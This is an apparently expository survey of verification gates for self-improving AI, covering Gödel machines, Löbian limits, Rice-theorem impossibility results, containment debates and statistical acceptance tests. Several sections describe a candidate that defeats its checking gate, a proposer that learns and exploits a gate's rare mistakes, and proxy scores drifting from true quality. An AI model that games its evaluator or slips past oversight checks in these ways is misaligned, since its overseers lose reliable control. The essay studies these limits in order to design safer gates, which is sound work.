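Schmidhuber argued that later rewrites can't be destructive, because the proof that justifies the first rewrite must already cover them. The obstacle casts doubt on whether the machine could find such a proof. Fallenstein and Soares add a second difficulty. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that a contradiction would accidentally lead its present code to the best possible rewrite. One general method of proving that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on with the present code therefore fails, but their analysis doesn't rule out other methods. If a rewrite only speeds up a subroutine, for example, the machine might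 be able to compare the futures with and without it step by step.

The obstacle is also weaker for a rewrite that deletes the searcher, because the successor produces no proofs that would have to be trusted. With the $400 fee, the machine can also prove that continuing can't be better, even if its present code happens to find a perfect rewrite. A Gödel machine's last rewrite may therefore be easier to justify than any earlier one.

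### The procrastination paradox

Giving an agent more trust in its successors can lead to the opposite failure. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice again with the same code. It reasons as follows:

1. If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it is safe to wait again.
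2. If I have such a proof, a later version will press the button.
3. Either way, somebody presses it, so I can wait.

Every later version reasons in the same way, so no version ever presses the button. The argument doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs, hoping to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it had the same flaw in almost the same form.

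The final act could also be a halt. If a designer requires only that the coding agent stop modifying itself eventually, each version could leave the stopping to a later one. A deadline prevents this because the last version has no successor to rely on. A small penalty for delay also prevents it. If stopping is worth 1 today and 0.99 tomorrow, waiting can't be worth more than 0.99, so no version with true axioms can prove that waiting is just as good.

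An agent that uses ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that its successor will. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC, and warn that removing the obstacle may bring the paradox back.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the principle that whatever ZFC proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, so it can justify seven rewrites in this way, ending at ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory as a basis for self-improvement. The scheme resembles a budget rule, since designers could choose the starting number, but it isn't a reliable one, because an agent that has reached ZFC can still approve any successor it can justify by some other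 argument.

A more promising result by Benja Fallenstein reverses the order. There is an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is right whenever it proves that a certain kind of condition holds at every time. The condition must be one that a computation can check for any given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". An agent can use this sequence to justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

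Under this restriction on form, each version could trust a successor's proof that the agent makes no changes after round 200, because a single change after that round would refute the claim. It could not trust a proof that the agent will stop eventually, because no finite record of changes can refute that claim.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that give less weight to later rewards, using weights with a finite sum. If each step counts half as much as the one before, and no step is worth more than 1, everything after the first ten steps is worth less than a thousandth of the maximum total. The agent can therefore restate a comparison of infinite totals as a series of claims of the right form, each about a finite period.

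Instead of requiring certainty, *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities as it computes for longer. The algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Such trust requires more than expecting no error in a particular direction. For example, a program might give a statement a probability of 0.5 and expect to be confidently wrong tomorrow, with a probability near 0 if the statement is true and near 1 if it is false. The average probability it expects for tomorrow is still 0.5, but it doesn't trust tomorrow's judgment. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the stronger property, that a logical inductor expects its continued reasoning to be accurate.

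This is trust in what the same program would conclude after more computation. A self-improving agent must instead decide whether to trust a different program, which may choose its actions differently. The results also describe what the algorithm learns eventually, so they don't guarantee that it will have learned to trust itself by the time it has to approve a particular rewrite.

Another option is to exempt part of the system from rewriting. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would prefer to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm that is still general enough for the AI to become very powerful. The commenter suggests that this might make it easier to show that the AI ends up with desirable properties. The read-only verifier that some coding agents work with is a modest step in this direction. This approach gives up Schmidhuber's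 goal of a machine that can rewrite everything, but it avoids the need for a verifier to approve its own replacement.

### Why proof remains impractical

Nobody appears to have built a practical Gödel machine. One reason is that the search for proofs can take too long. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. If there are ten possible instructions, each extra instruction divides a program's share by ten. A program of 20 instructions gets 10⁻²⁰ of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take around 10²³ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about three million years. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is optimal up to a constant factor, but here that factor is 10²⁰. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof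 required for the change.

Better theorem provers would shorten the search for proofs, but they wouldn't supply the axioms. To prove that a new search tool will help with next year's bugs, the coding agent needs axioms about what programmers will write and which mistakes they will make, and nobody knows how to state these precisely. Schmidhuber allows for probabilistic axioms and for hardware that sometimes fails, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities. He also leaves open which generally useful theorems the designers should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

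Practical systems have therefore relied on evidence. Schmidhuber's earlier programs used a "success-story algorithm", which periodically undoes any self-modification that hasn't led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method measures only the past usefulness of a change. Other designs still require each change to pass a formal check, but use statistical tests instead of proof.

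*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, is a recent attempt to approximate the Gödel machine. It concerns coding agents that edit their own code and produce a branching tree of versions. Earlier systems of this kind chose which version to develop further by its score on a programming benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that this score poorly predicts how much a version will go on to improve itself. They propose a measure inspired by the biological clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. As in the target theorem, the value of a change includes the later changes it makes possible, but the measure estimates that value instead of proving it.

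## Why no automatic check can recognise every improvement

A search for proofs may take millions of years, and a benchmark gives only an estimate. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, proves that no program can always decide correctly whether a proposed change is an improvement if the changes can be arbitrary programs. A similar argument applies to a program that checks whether a system has reached its quality target.

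### Sound gates and complete gates

Let J(p) be the true quality of a program p. As before, V(p, q) = 1 means that the gate accepts q in place of the incumbent p. Moser and colleagues define two properties that a designer would like it to have:

- The gate is sound if it accepts only genuine improvements, so V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p).
- The gate is complete if it accepts every genuine improvement, so J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

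Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. It is hard to build a gate that has both properties and always returns a verdict, which a loop needs because it can't wait forever.

### A rewrite that contradicts the gate

The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. J(p) is 1 if p, when given the input 0, eventually finishes and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0. The argument runs as follows:

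1. Suppose a gate V always returns a verdict and is both sound and complete.
2. Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
3. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on p and q. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so it has accepted a change that is no improvement. It is not sound.
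5. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so it has rejected a genuine improvement. It is not complete.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can run the gate on its own code, as q does in step 3, even though this may look circular. This is possible for much the same reason that a Gödel machine can contain a full description of itself.

The proof also relies on the gate always returning a verdict. If the gate ran forever on q, then q would never output anything. The gate would have made no mistake, but the loop would be stuck.

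The proof works not only for scores of 0 and 1 but for any measure J that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, a rewrite of the coding agent could behave like the version that repairs 70 bugs if the gate accepts it, and like one that repairs 96 if the gate rejects it. A better definition of quality would not help, because the proof holds even when J measures exactly what the designers want.

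Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof uses classical techniques and that this first theorem closely restates Rice's theorem, from 1953. Their additions include an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They regard it as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task well.

### Searching, randomness and secrecy

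Requiring the gate to judge every possible change correctly may be too strict, since a loop needs only one good change whenever the proposer offers any. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that receives the proposer's list of candidates, and even the code that generates the list. The program must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found none.

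This task is also impossible. Suppose the list contains one candidate, q, followed by endless copies of the incumbent. Candidate q runs the search program on this same list, outputs 0 if the search picks q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search picks q, then q outputs 0 and fails. If the search picks a copy of the incumbent, it has not picked an improvement. If it reports that it found nothing, it has missed q, which outputs 1 and therefore succeeds.

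The same trick defeats an ideal no-progress rule, which would end the loop only if no proposed change were an improvement. The candidate only has to succeed when the rule reports that no improvement is left, and fail when it reports that one remains.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips ten coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. An ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of flips and accept the candidate if at least half of them lead to acceptance. That program would never be wrong, but the first theorem rules out such a program. The same argument works for any number of flips, so every randomised gate that always returns a verdict must be wrong more than a third of the time on some pair.

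Designers could also keep the gate's code secret. A proposer that can't see the code can't copy it into a candidate, but the candidate that would defeat the gate still exists, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. Secrecy protects against a particular proposer, and that protection may weaken as the proposer learns from each acceptance and rejection how the gate behaves. Using different agents to propose and review candidates makes no difference in principle, because a single program can simulate both.

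The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to bring in judgments from outside the loop, but it isn't evidence that people judge better. If an engineer approves whatever passes a fixed checklist, the theorems apply to the checklist.

### The same limit for a quality target

Moser and colleagues compare one version of a system with another and make no claim about fixed targets, but Rice's theorem can be applied directly to fixed targets. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided some programs have the property and others don't. No program that always finishes can correctly decide whether any given program has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines.

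"True quality of at least 95%" is a property of the right kind if quality depends only on the agent's outputs and some programs reach 95% while others don't. The proof can follow the same pattern as before. For any check that answers "reached" or "not reached", we can write an agent that runs the check on its own code. The agent then makes the check wrong by behaving like the version that repairs 70% of bugs if the answer is "reached", and like one that repairs 96% if the answer is "not reached".

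A check can wrongly report that an agent has reached its target, which stops the loop too early, or it can fail to detect that the agent has reached it, so the loop keeps changing an agent that is already good enough. If the target is a safety limit, the second error is the dangerous one, because the system has passed the limit while the check reports that it hasn't.

A target can still be easier to confirm than an improvement. Suppose the target is to repair 95 of 100 specified bugs, with no time limit, and that a program can recognise a correct repair. The company can run the agent on all 100 bugs in parallel and announce success as soon as 95 repairs are correct. If the agent never reaches 95, the company may wait forever without finding out. But to confirm that a new version is better than the incumbent, the company must also know that the incumbent would never finish its remaining repairs,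 which no amount of waiting can establish.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

Real test suites have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that a reliable search is possible with limits on how long each program may run in a test, how many proposals the loop considers, and how long the proposer may take to produce each one. The search tests the incumbent, then the proposals one by one, and returns the first that scores higher within the time allowed. If none does, it reports that it found none.

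With a single ten-minute test and 50 proposals that each get five minutes to be produced, the search takes at most 51 × 10 + 50 × 5 = 760 minutes, or just under 13 hours. It returns only proposals that score higher than the incumbent, and it misses none that do so within the limits. The troublesome candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search before answering. That search includes a ten-minute run of the candidate itself, so the candidate would run out of time and score 0.

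Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the time-limited score, because two programs that give the same outputs can run at different speeds and so get different scores. The time limits can differ between candidates, provided the gate can calculate them in advance.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on a similar restriction. It aims to prove that a system able to describe its own functions can improve itself recursively. It avoids Rice's theorem by judging each change over a finite simulated period, so its proof holds only for such a period.

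Whether a time limit makes the gate miss real improvements depends on what the designers want. If customers need each repair within ten minutes, a ten-minute limit is part of true quality, but if they would gladly wait overnight, the gate ignores repairs they would value. The no-progress report means only that none of these 50 proposals scored higher within ten minutes, and the fifty-first might.

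For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, a time limit alone isn't enough. Moser and colleagues also require finitely many possible actions and observations, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate as exact fractions. Even then the calculation can be enormous, because ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give up to 10²⁰ histories to consider. If the scores can be arbitrary real numbers, a program can approximate them to any precision but may never establish which of two nearly equal scores is higher. The gate could accept a change only when the approximation shows a lead of at least some fixed margin, but it would then miss smaller improvements.

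### How accepted updates can make a system worse

The guarantee covers one update at a time, measured by the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence in which every update passes the gate and every update makes the system worse. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
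| Original | none | 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 1–3 | none | 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the system solve one more task quickly and stop solving another that it used to solve slowly. The gate can't detect the loss because it already counted the slow solution as a failure. If the target is a measured score of 3, the loop ends after the third update and reports success, even though the system's true score has halved. With 100 tasks, fifty such updates would raise the measured score from 0 to 50 and lower the true score from 100 to 50.

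No update in this sequence contains a copy of the gate or is designed to deceive it. The sequence shows what such a gate can permit, but not how often this happens. It would be harmless if slow solutions had no value. When they do have value, a proxy score can diverge from true quality in this way, as well as through the statistical effects of selecting for high scores.

Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. The repeat has to include earlier versions, because a longer test of the final version alone would not reveal the loss. The final version in the sequence has a time-limited score and a true score of 3, while an older version scores up to 6 in the longer test. It is still unknown how fast quality can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

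### What a proof-based gate misses

A gate like the Gödel machine's, which accepts a change only with a proof that J(q) > J(p), is sound if its axioms are true. But it can't be complete, as Moser and colleagues show for their simple measure, in which a program succeeds by outputting 1. The argument can be spelled out as follows:

1. A program can list every pair (p, q) that the gate could ever accept, by generating all possible proofs one after another and checking each.
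2. Suppose a program could list every genuine improvement. Choose a q that is known to succeed. The pairs in the list that contain this q would then give a list of every p that fails, including those that fail because they run forever.
3. To find out whether any program p succeeds, one could then run p while watching this list. Either p would output 1, or p would appear in the list. That would decide whether an arbitrary program succeeds, which Rice's theorem rules out.
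4. So no program can list every genuine improvement, and the gate must miss some.
5. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the gate's list by hand and the list would be complete. So it misses infinitely many.

Under this measure, the gate misses only improvements over incumbents whose failure it can't prove, for instance because they run forever for reasons the axioms don't capture. If the incumbent finishes with a wrong answer, its failure is clear, and a record of the candidate's successful run is enough to prove an improvement. But if success means giving the right answer to every one of infinitely many inputs, no finite record is enough, and the gate misses infinitely many good candidates even when the incumbent's failure is obvious.

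A loop can keep improving forever even if its gate misses infinitely many improvements, for example if the gate accepts every other one. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers the probability in each round that the gate accepts a safe change. If these probabilities have a finite sum over all future rounds, the system almost surely stops improving after finitely many rounds. Suppose the proposer offers one good change per round, and the gate's chance of accepting it starts at 1/2 and halves each time. The expected number of accepted changes is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the system almost surely stops improving, at a level that nobody chose.

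### Can anyone check that a superintelligence is safe?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a better-known argument of this type, about harm. It imagines a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on data D would harm people. It then describes a new program that runs another program T on input I, in isolation, and then does something harmful. This new program causes harm if and only if T finishes. A working Harm function could therefore be used to tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in general.

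They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Their definition requires a gate that is sound and complete. A strategy that blocks everything prevents harm but doesn't qualify as containment, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence and conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. This matters for any plan to halt a system at that level. Their argument again rules out only a single test that works for every program, so a more limited test might still identify a particular system as superintelligent.

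"Busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before finishing, illustrate the difficulty. The best known program with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and the best known with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. A very small program can therefore run far longer than any test would last. For each fixed size, some method can identify the busy beaver, but the method must become more complex without limit as the programs grow. By analogy, a gate that is adequate for version 1 of a self-improving system might be inadequate for version 50.

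### Machines built to finish

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can verify an arbitrary AI, and reply that engineers should not build arbitrary AIs. They would assemble systems from components with proven properties, and they would require every system to finish its computation. ("Halt" in their title means terminate, not stop self-modification.)

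An ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its input has L bits, one could in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ inputs, so the question is decidable. But a prompt of 100 characters at eight bits each has about 10²⁴¹ possible values, too many for any computer to check.

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default, so nobody has to predict the system's behaviour. The filter works well for blocking forbidden outputs but poorly for meeting quality targets. If the target is to fix a bug, for example, a harmless default doesn't fix it.

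The main threat to guaranteed termination is an outer loop that keeps restarting the model. Melo and colleagues suggest counting steps across the whole process, or subtracting a growing time penalty from the agent's utility. In one version, the penalty after time t is α × e^(βt). If success is worth $10,000 and the penalty after t hours is e^(0.1t) dollars, the penalty exceeds the value of success after about 92 hours.

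Requiring the cost to keep rising and eventually exceed any possible reward doesn't quite guarantee that an agent will stop. The agent can't recover what it has already spent, so it compares the cost of another hour with what that hour might gain. If the total cost levelled off just above $10,000, continuing could always look worthwhile. The exponential cost avoids this problem because, after about 115 hours, one more hour costs more than the whole prize.

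A program that only outputs a blank page always terminates but never repairs a bug. Melo and colleagues agree that termination doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but claim that it makes good behaviour decidable. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, as their exhaustive check assumes, but false if inputs can be of any length.

A program can take a number n, run some other program M for n steps, and output 0 if M has finished by then and 1 if it hasn't. This program always terminates, but it outputs 1 on every input only if M never finishes, and no general method can determine that. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) gives further examples from a large class of programs that always terminate. Rice's theorem is false for this class, because running such a program shows what it does with a particular input. But no program can decide, for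 every program in the class, whether two different inputs ever produce the same output. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out exactly which properties are decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a further objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that Melo and colleagues can check one finite machine at a time, but not the machine it turns itself into next. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a verified safety property will survive a system's next change to itself, and concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving. If so, halting self-modification has a benefit besides limiting capability, because a single successful check remains valid.

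Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion concerns systems that can rewrite themselves in any way. If every permitted rewrite has to leave the output filter in place, the filter will still block the forbidden outputs as the system changes. He allows for such measures, but in his view each sacrifices freedom in how the system may change, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. That sacrifice seems reasonable for most products. A step counter that covers the whole loop, including every later version, also limits the number of versions, provided the system can't reset it.

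### Do worst-case theorems matter for ordinary systems?

A gate that is wrong about one program in a trillion is neither sound nor complete in the strict sense, but most companies would gladly use it. The theorems don't establish how often a gate must fail, and their proofs use candidate programs that no engineer would write by accident.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a similar objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, pointing out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers have formally verified that an operating system meets its specification.

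Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that verification methods for restricted classes of programs are useless here, because a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that designers could build the machine so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. CSER seems right, though it also warns that complex systems may be very hard to predict in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate check could have an error rate as small as one likes, but not zero.

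Self-improvement weakens the objection somewhat, because the proposer, rather than the engineers, chooses which programs to verify. A rewrite that stops the search tool from cutting off long files need not depend on the gate's verdict. But a proposer that sees thousands of verdicts may learn which changes the gate accepts, whether or not they are improvements. It can then find the gate's rare mistakes much more often than it would by chance.

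Designers can limit this by restricting what the proposer may change. If the coding agent can only choose among 12 settings for its search tool, the gate can test all 12, and no setting can contain a copy of the gate. But such an agent can't invent a better search tool. Moser and colleagues leave open which restrictions restore which guarantees. They prove that every gate is wrong about at least one program, but they don't claim that useful gates are impossible. A designer who wants to allow open-ended changes therefore has to decide how much error to accept.

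## Statistical tests in place of proofs

Statistical tests let a designer quantify how often a gate accepts a bad change or rejects a good one. But a self-improving system is tested many times, and each test is another chance for a bad change to pass by luck.

Suppose the company's coding agent truly repairs 94% of bugs, and the loop ends when the agent repairs at least 380 of 400 new bugs (95%). By the normal approximation, the agent passes about 23% of the time. If it fails, it changes itself and takes a new test. If ten successive versions all repair 94% of bugs, the chance that at least one passes and causes a false stop is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%, even though every test uses new bugs and the agent doesn't cheat.

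The company could keep the total chance of a false stop below 5% over ten tests by allowing each test an error rate of 0.5%, which means requiring 391 correct repairs. But an agent that truly repairs 96% of bugs, and so has met the target, would pass that test only about 4% of the time. Even an agent at 98% would fail more than a quarter of the time. With samples of this size, the company can avoid false stops only by letting the loop keep changing agents that are already good enough. If the target is a safety limit, the company should instead let the loop continue only while the evidence shows that the agent is still below the limit.

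Luck also affects which changes a loop keeps, because most loops keep any change that raises the score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small language models that edited their own prompts and were scored on the same 40 problems in every round. When no real improvement was available, the loop still kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and between 72% and 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 fresh problems. One model lost 4.9 points. A no-progress rule might take a long time to end such a loop, because chance keeps producing apparent progress.

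### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system may accept a change that is no improvement, but its designers set in advance a limit on the probability that this ever happens.

Let U be a system's expected score on a fixed distribution of tasks. The gain from the kth change to reach the test is

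μₖ = U(candidate) − U(incumbent)

The system makes an error if it accepts a change with μₖ ≤ 0, so useless changes count as errors along with harmful ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. The proposer tries out changes on development data and picks a candidate. It may use everything it has learned so far.
2. The loop freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves an error allowance αₖ for this attempt before seeing any results.
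4. It runs both versions on newly drawn confirmation tasks and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
5. It records the attempt. A failed attempt uses up its allowance too.

The development and confirmation data have to be separate because the best development score among many candidates is probably partly due to luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new tasks.

The allowances come from an error budget δ, which covers the whole life of the system. One way to divide it is to give the kth attempt αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are.

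Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a non-improvement is then at most δ. The proof is short:

1. Once the loop has frozen both versions, the candidate either is an improvement or isn't, even if nobody knows which.
2. If it isn't, the test accepts it with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
3. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.
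4. That sum is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ.

The attempts need not be independent, so the proposer can learn from earlier test results. It also follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true score never falls. By comparison, ten independent tests of useless changes, each at the 5% level, would wrongly accept at least one up to 40% of the time.

A gate that rejects everything also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee progress. It also doesn't certify that the agent has reached the 95% target, since each version can be better than the last and still fall short. To certify that, the company would have to test the agent against the fixed 95% figure and count each of those tests against a budget as well.

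Getting fresh tasks for every attempt may be expensive. Wu and colleagues allow a loop to draw tasks at random from the same large pool each time, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool, and the system might learn the pool without getting better at anything else. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes reusing one fixed set of tasks in every round and correcting for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. For example, suppose the proposer learns only whether the gate accepted each change. Its tenth candidate then depends on nine earlier verdicts, so it could be any of 512 programs. Over ten rounds there are 1,023 possible candidates, and dividing a 5% budget equally among them leaves about 0.005% for each.

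### A test that anyone may check at any time

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of tasks in advance. If an engineer looks at the results after every task and stops as soon as they are good enough, she gives the candidate many chances to pass, which raises the error rate. But fixing the number in advance wastes evaluations when a candidate is obviously better.

Wu and colleagues therefore offer a test that works like a series of bets, and ZayxShawn uses a simple version of it. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does. If both succeed or both fail, the wealth stays the same. The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because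 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Let p be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, and suppose the gate stops betting when it does. The expected wealth is then at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This bound holds no matter when or how often anyone checks the results, which is why statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. Changing the fraction of its wealth that the gate bets doesn't affect this guarantee, though a poor choice makes it miss more improvements.

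ZayxShawn applies the 5% limit to each candidate separately, with no lifetime budget. In experiments that included one large, real improvement, this gate accepted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule of keeping any higher score. A correction across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the improvement. Without such a correction, however, a loop that tests 1,000 useless changes could accept 50 of them on average. *SAGE* (2026) describes another gate that keeps an edit only when the paired results are unlikely to be noise.

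### What the gate gained and what it cost

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a program that estimates integrals numerically. The program could change only the number of intervals into which it divides the range of each function. Quality was the share of 36 integrals that it estimated to within a given tolerance. For each of two tolerances, they simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. These are the results for the looser one:

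| Rule for adopting a change | Runs that adopted a non-improvement | Final quality | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better score in a screening on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each change | None | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the full gate with a lifetime budget | None | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The full gate prevented the errors but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. It made no errors in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%. The separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment supports confirmation on new data but shows no benefit from the lifetime budget. With the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors and all three rules reached the same quality, so the full gate gained nothing from using more than three times as many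 evaluations as screening.

In a second experiment, with simulated changes of known value, the full gate made errors in fewer runs than separate 5% tests did, but it ended with lower quality and higher costs in all four settings. The share of runs with an error fell from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors the gate prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it also rejected useful changes. In one setting with weak improvements, it accepted an average of 0.32 beneficial changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the separate tests, and its final gain in quality was about a quarter as large.

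Part of the trouble was that the gate's bets were too large for weak improvements, so its wealth tended to shrink even when the candidate was slightly better. A better betting strategy would have had limited benefit, because with the allowance left for a tenth attempt and at most 512 observations, no test could have detected an improvement of 0.10 on the experiment's scale more than about 15% of the time.

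The third experiment used a real image classifier, trained on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. In each of two rounds, the loop trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes the weights. It picked the copy that did best on development images as the candidate and compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a confirmation pool. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current model on 954, so the loop adopted the candidate. In the second round, the candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development images, but in confirmation only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the current model on 405, so the loop kept the current model.

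Wu and colleagues tested both models on images they had held back until the end. The adopted model scored 77.4%, up from 65.4%, and the rejected one scored only 0.04 points higher than its parent. The loop ended because they had set a limit of two attempts in advance. A single run with two decisions shows that the procedure can operate on a real model, but not how often it would make mistakes.

The current version of the paper no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements. One is a 40-round ImageNet run that adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. Under the assumptions Wu and colleagues consider, the lower bound on the gain at round 21 is below zero, so that change would not have passed. In another image task, the average gain over 25 pairs of training runs was 2.35 points, but the lower bound was also negative. These changes may have been real improvements, but the evidence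 was too thin to certify them. Even people designing a gate against lucky results can accept a positive average too readily.

### How much evidence a small improvement needs

For a test with a fixed number of paired tasks, n, Wu and colleagues show that the gate accepts a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β if

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose a change raises the agent's success rate by one percentage point, so μ = 0.01. With an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of accepting the change, the formula gives 20,000 × (1.73 + 1.27)², or about 180,000 paired tests. A ten-point improvement takes about 1,800. The one-point improvement takes about 327,000 if it is the tenth attempt and the 5% error budget covers all attempts over the system's lifetime.

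The formula is valid for any pattern of scores between 0 and 1, so it often requires more tasks than necessary. Suppose the two versions differ on only 5% of tasks, with the candidate winning on 3% and losing on 2%. By the normal approximation, about 3,100 paired tasks would then be enough for a single test at the 5% level, which is still far more than the 400 bugs in the company's test. The problem gets worse as the agent approaches its target, because later changes tend to bring smaller gains, and halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed.

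### When the error budget ends the loop

A finite error budget can by itself halt self-modification. Suppose each attempt uses ten tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. A candidate that is no better wins all ten with probability at most 1 in 1,024, or 0.098%. With a budget of 5%, the allowance falls from 0.119% on the sixth attempt to 0.089% on the seventh. From the seventh attempt on, even ten wins out of ten are not enough evidence to accept a change, so the loop can never accept another one, however good it is.

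Wu and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose every set of results that an attempt can produce is at most C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that brings no improvement. Then the gate accepts the kth candidate with probability at most C × αₖ, and the expected number of changes it ever accepts is at most C × δ. This bound is finite, so the system almost surely accepts only finitely many changes. For ten win-or-lose comparisons, C is 2¹⁰ and the bound is about 51. For 512 comparisons, C is 2⁵¹² and the bound is too large to help predict when the changes will end.

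This halt depends on how many attempts the loop has made, including failures, not on whether it has reached a quality target. An agent that repairs 60% of bugs can therefore run out of budget just as one that repairs 96% can. A proposer that submits many poor candidates makes the halt come sooner. The search for changes may also continue to use its full resources after the gate can no longer accept any.

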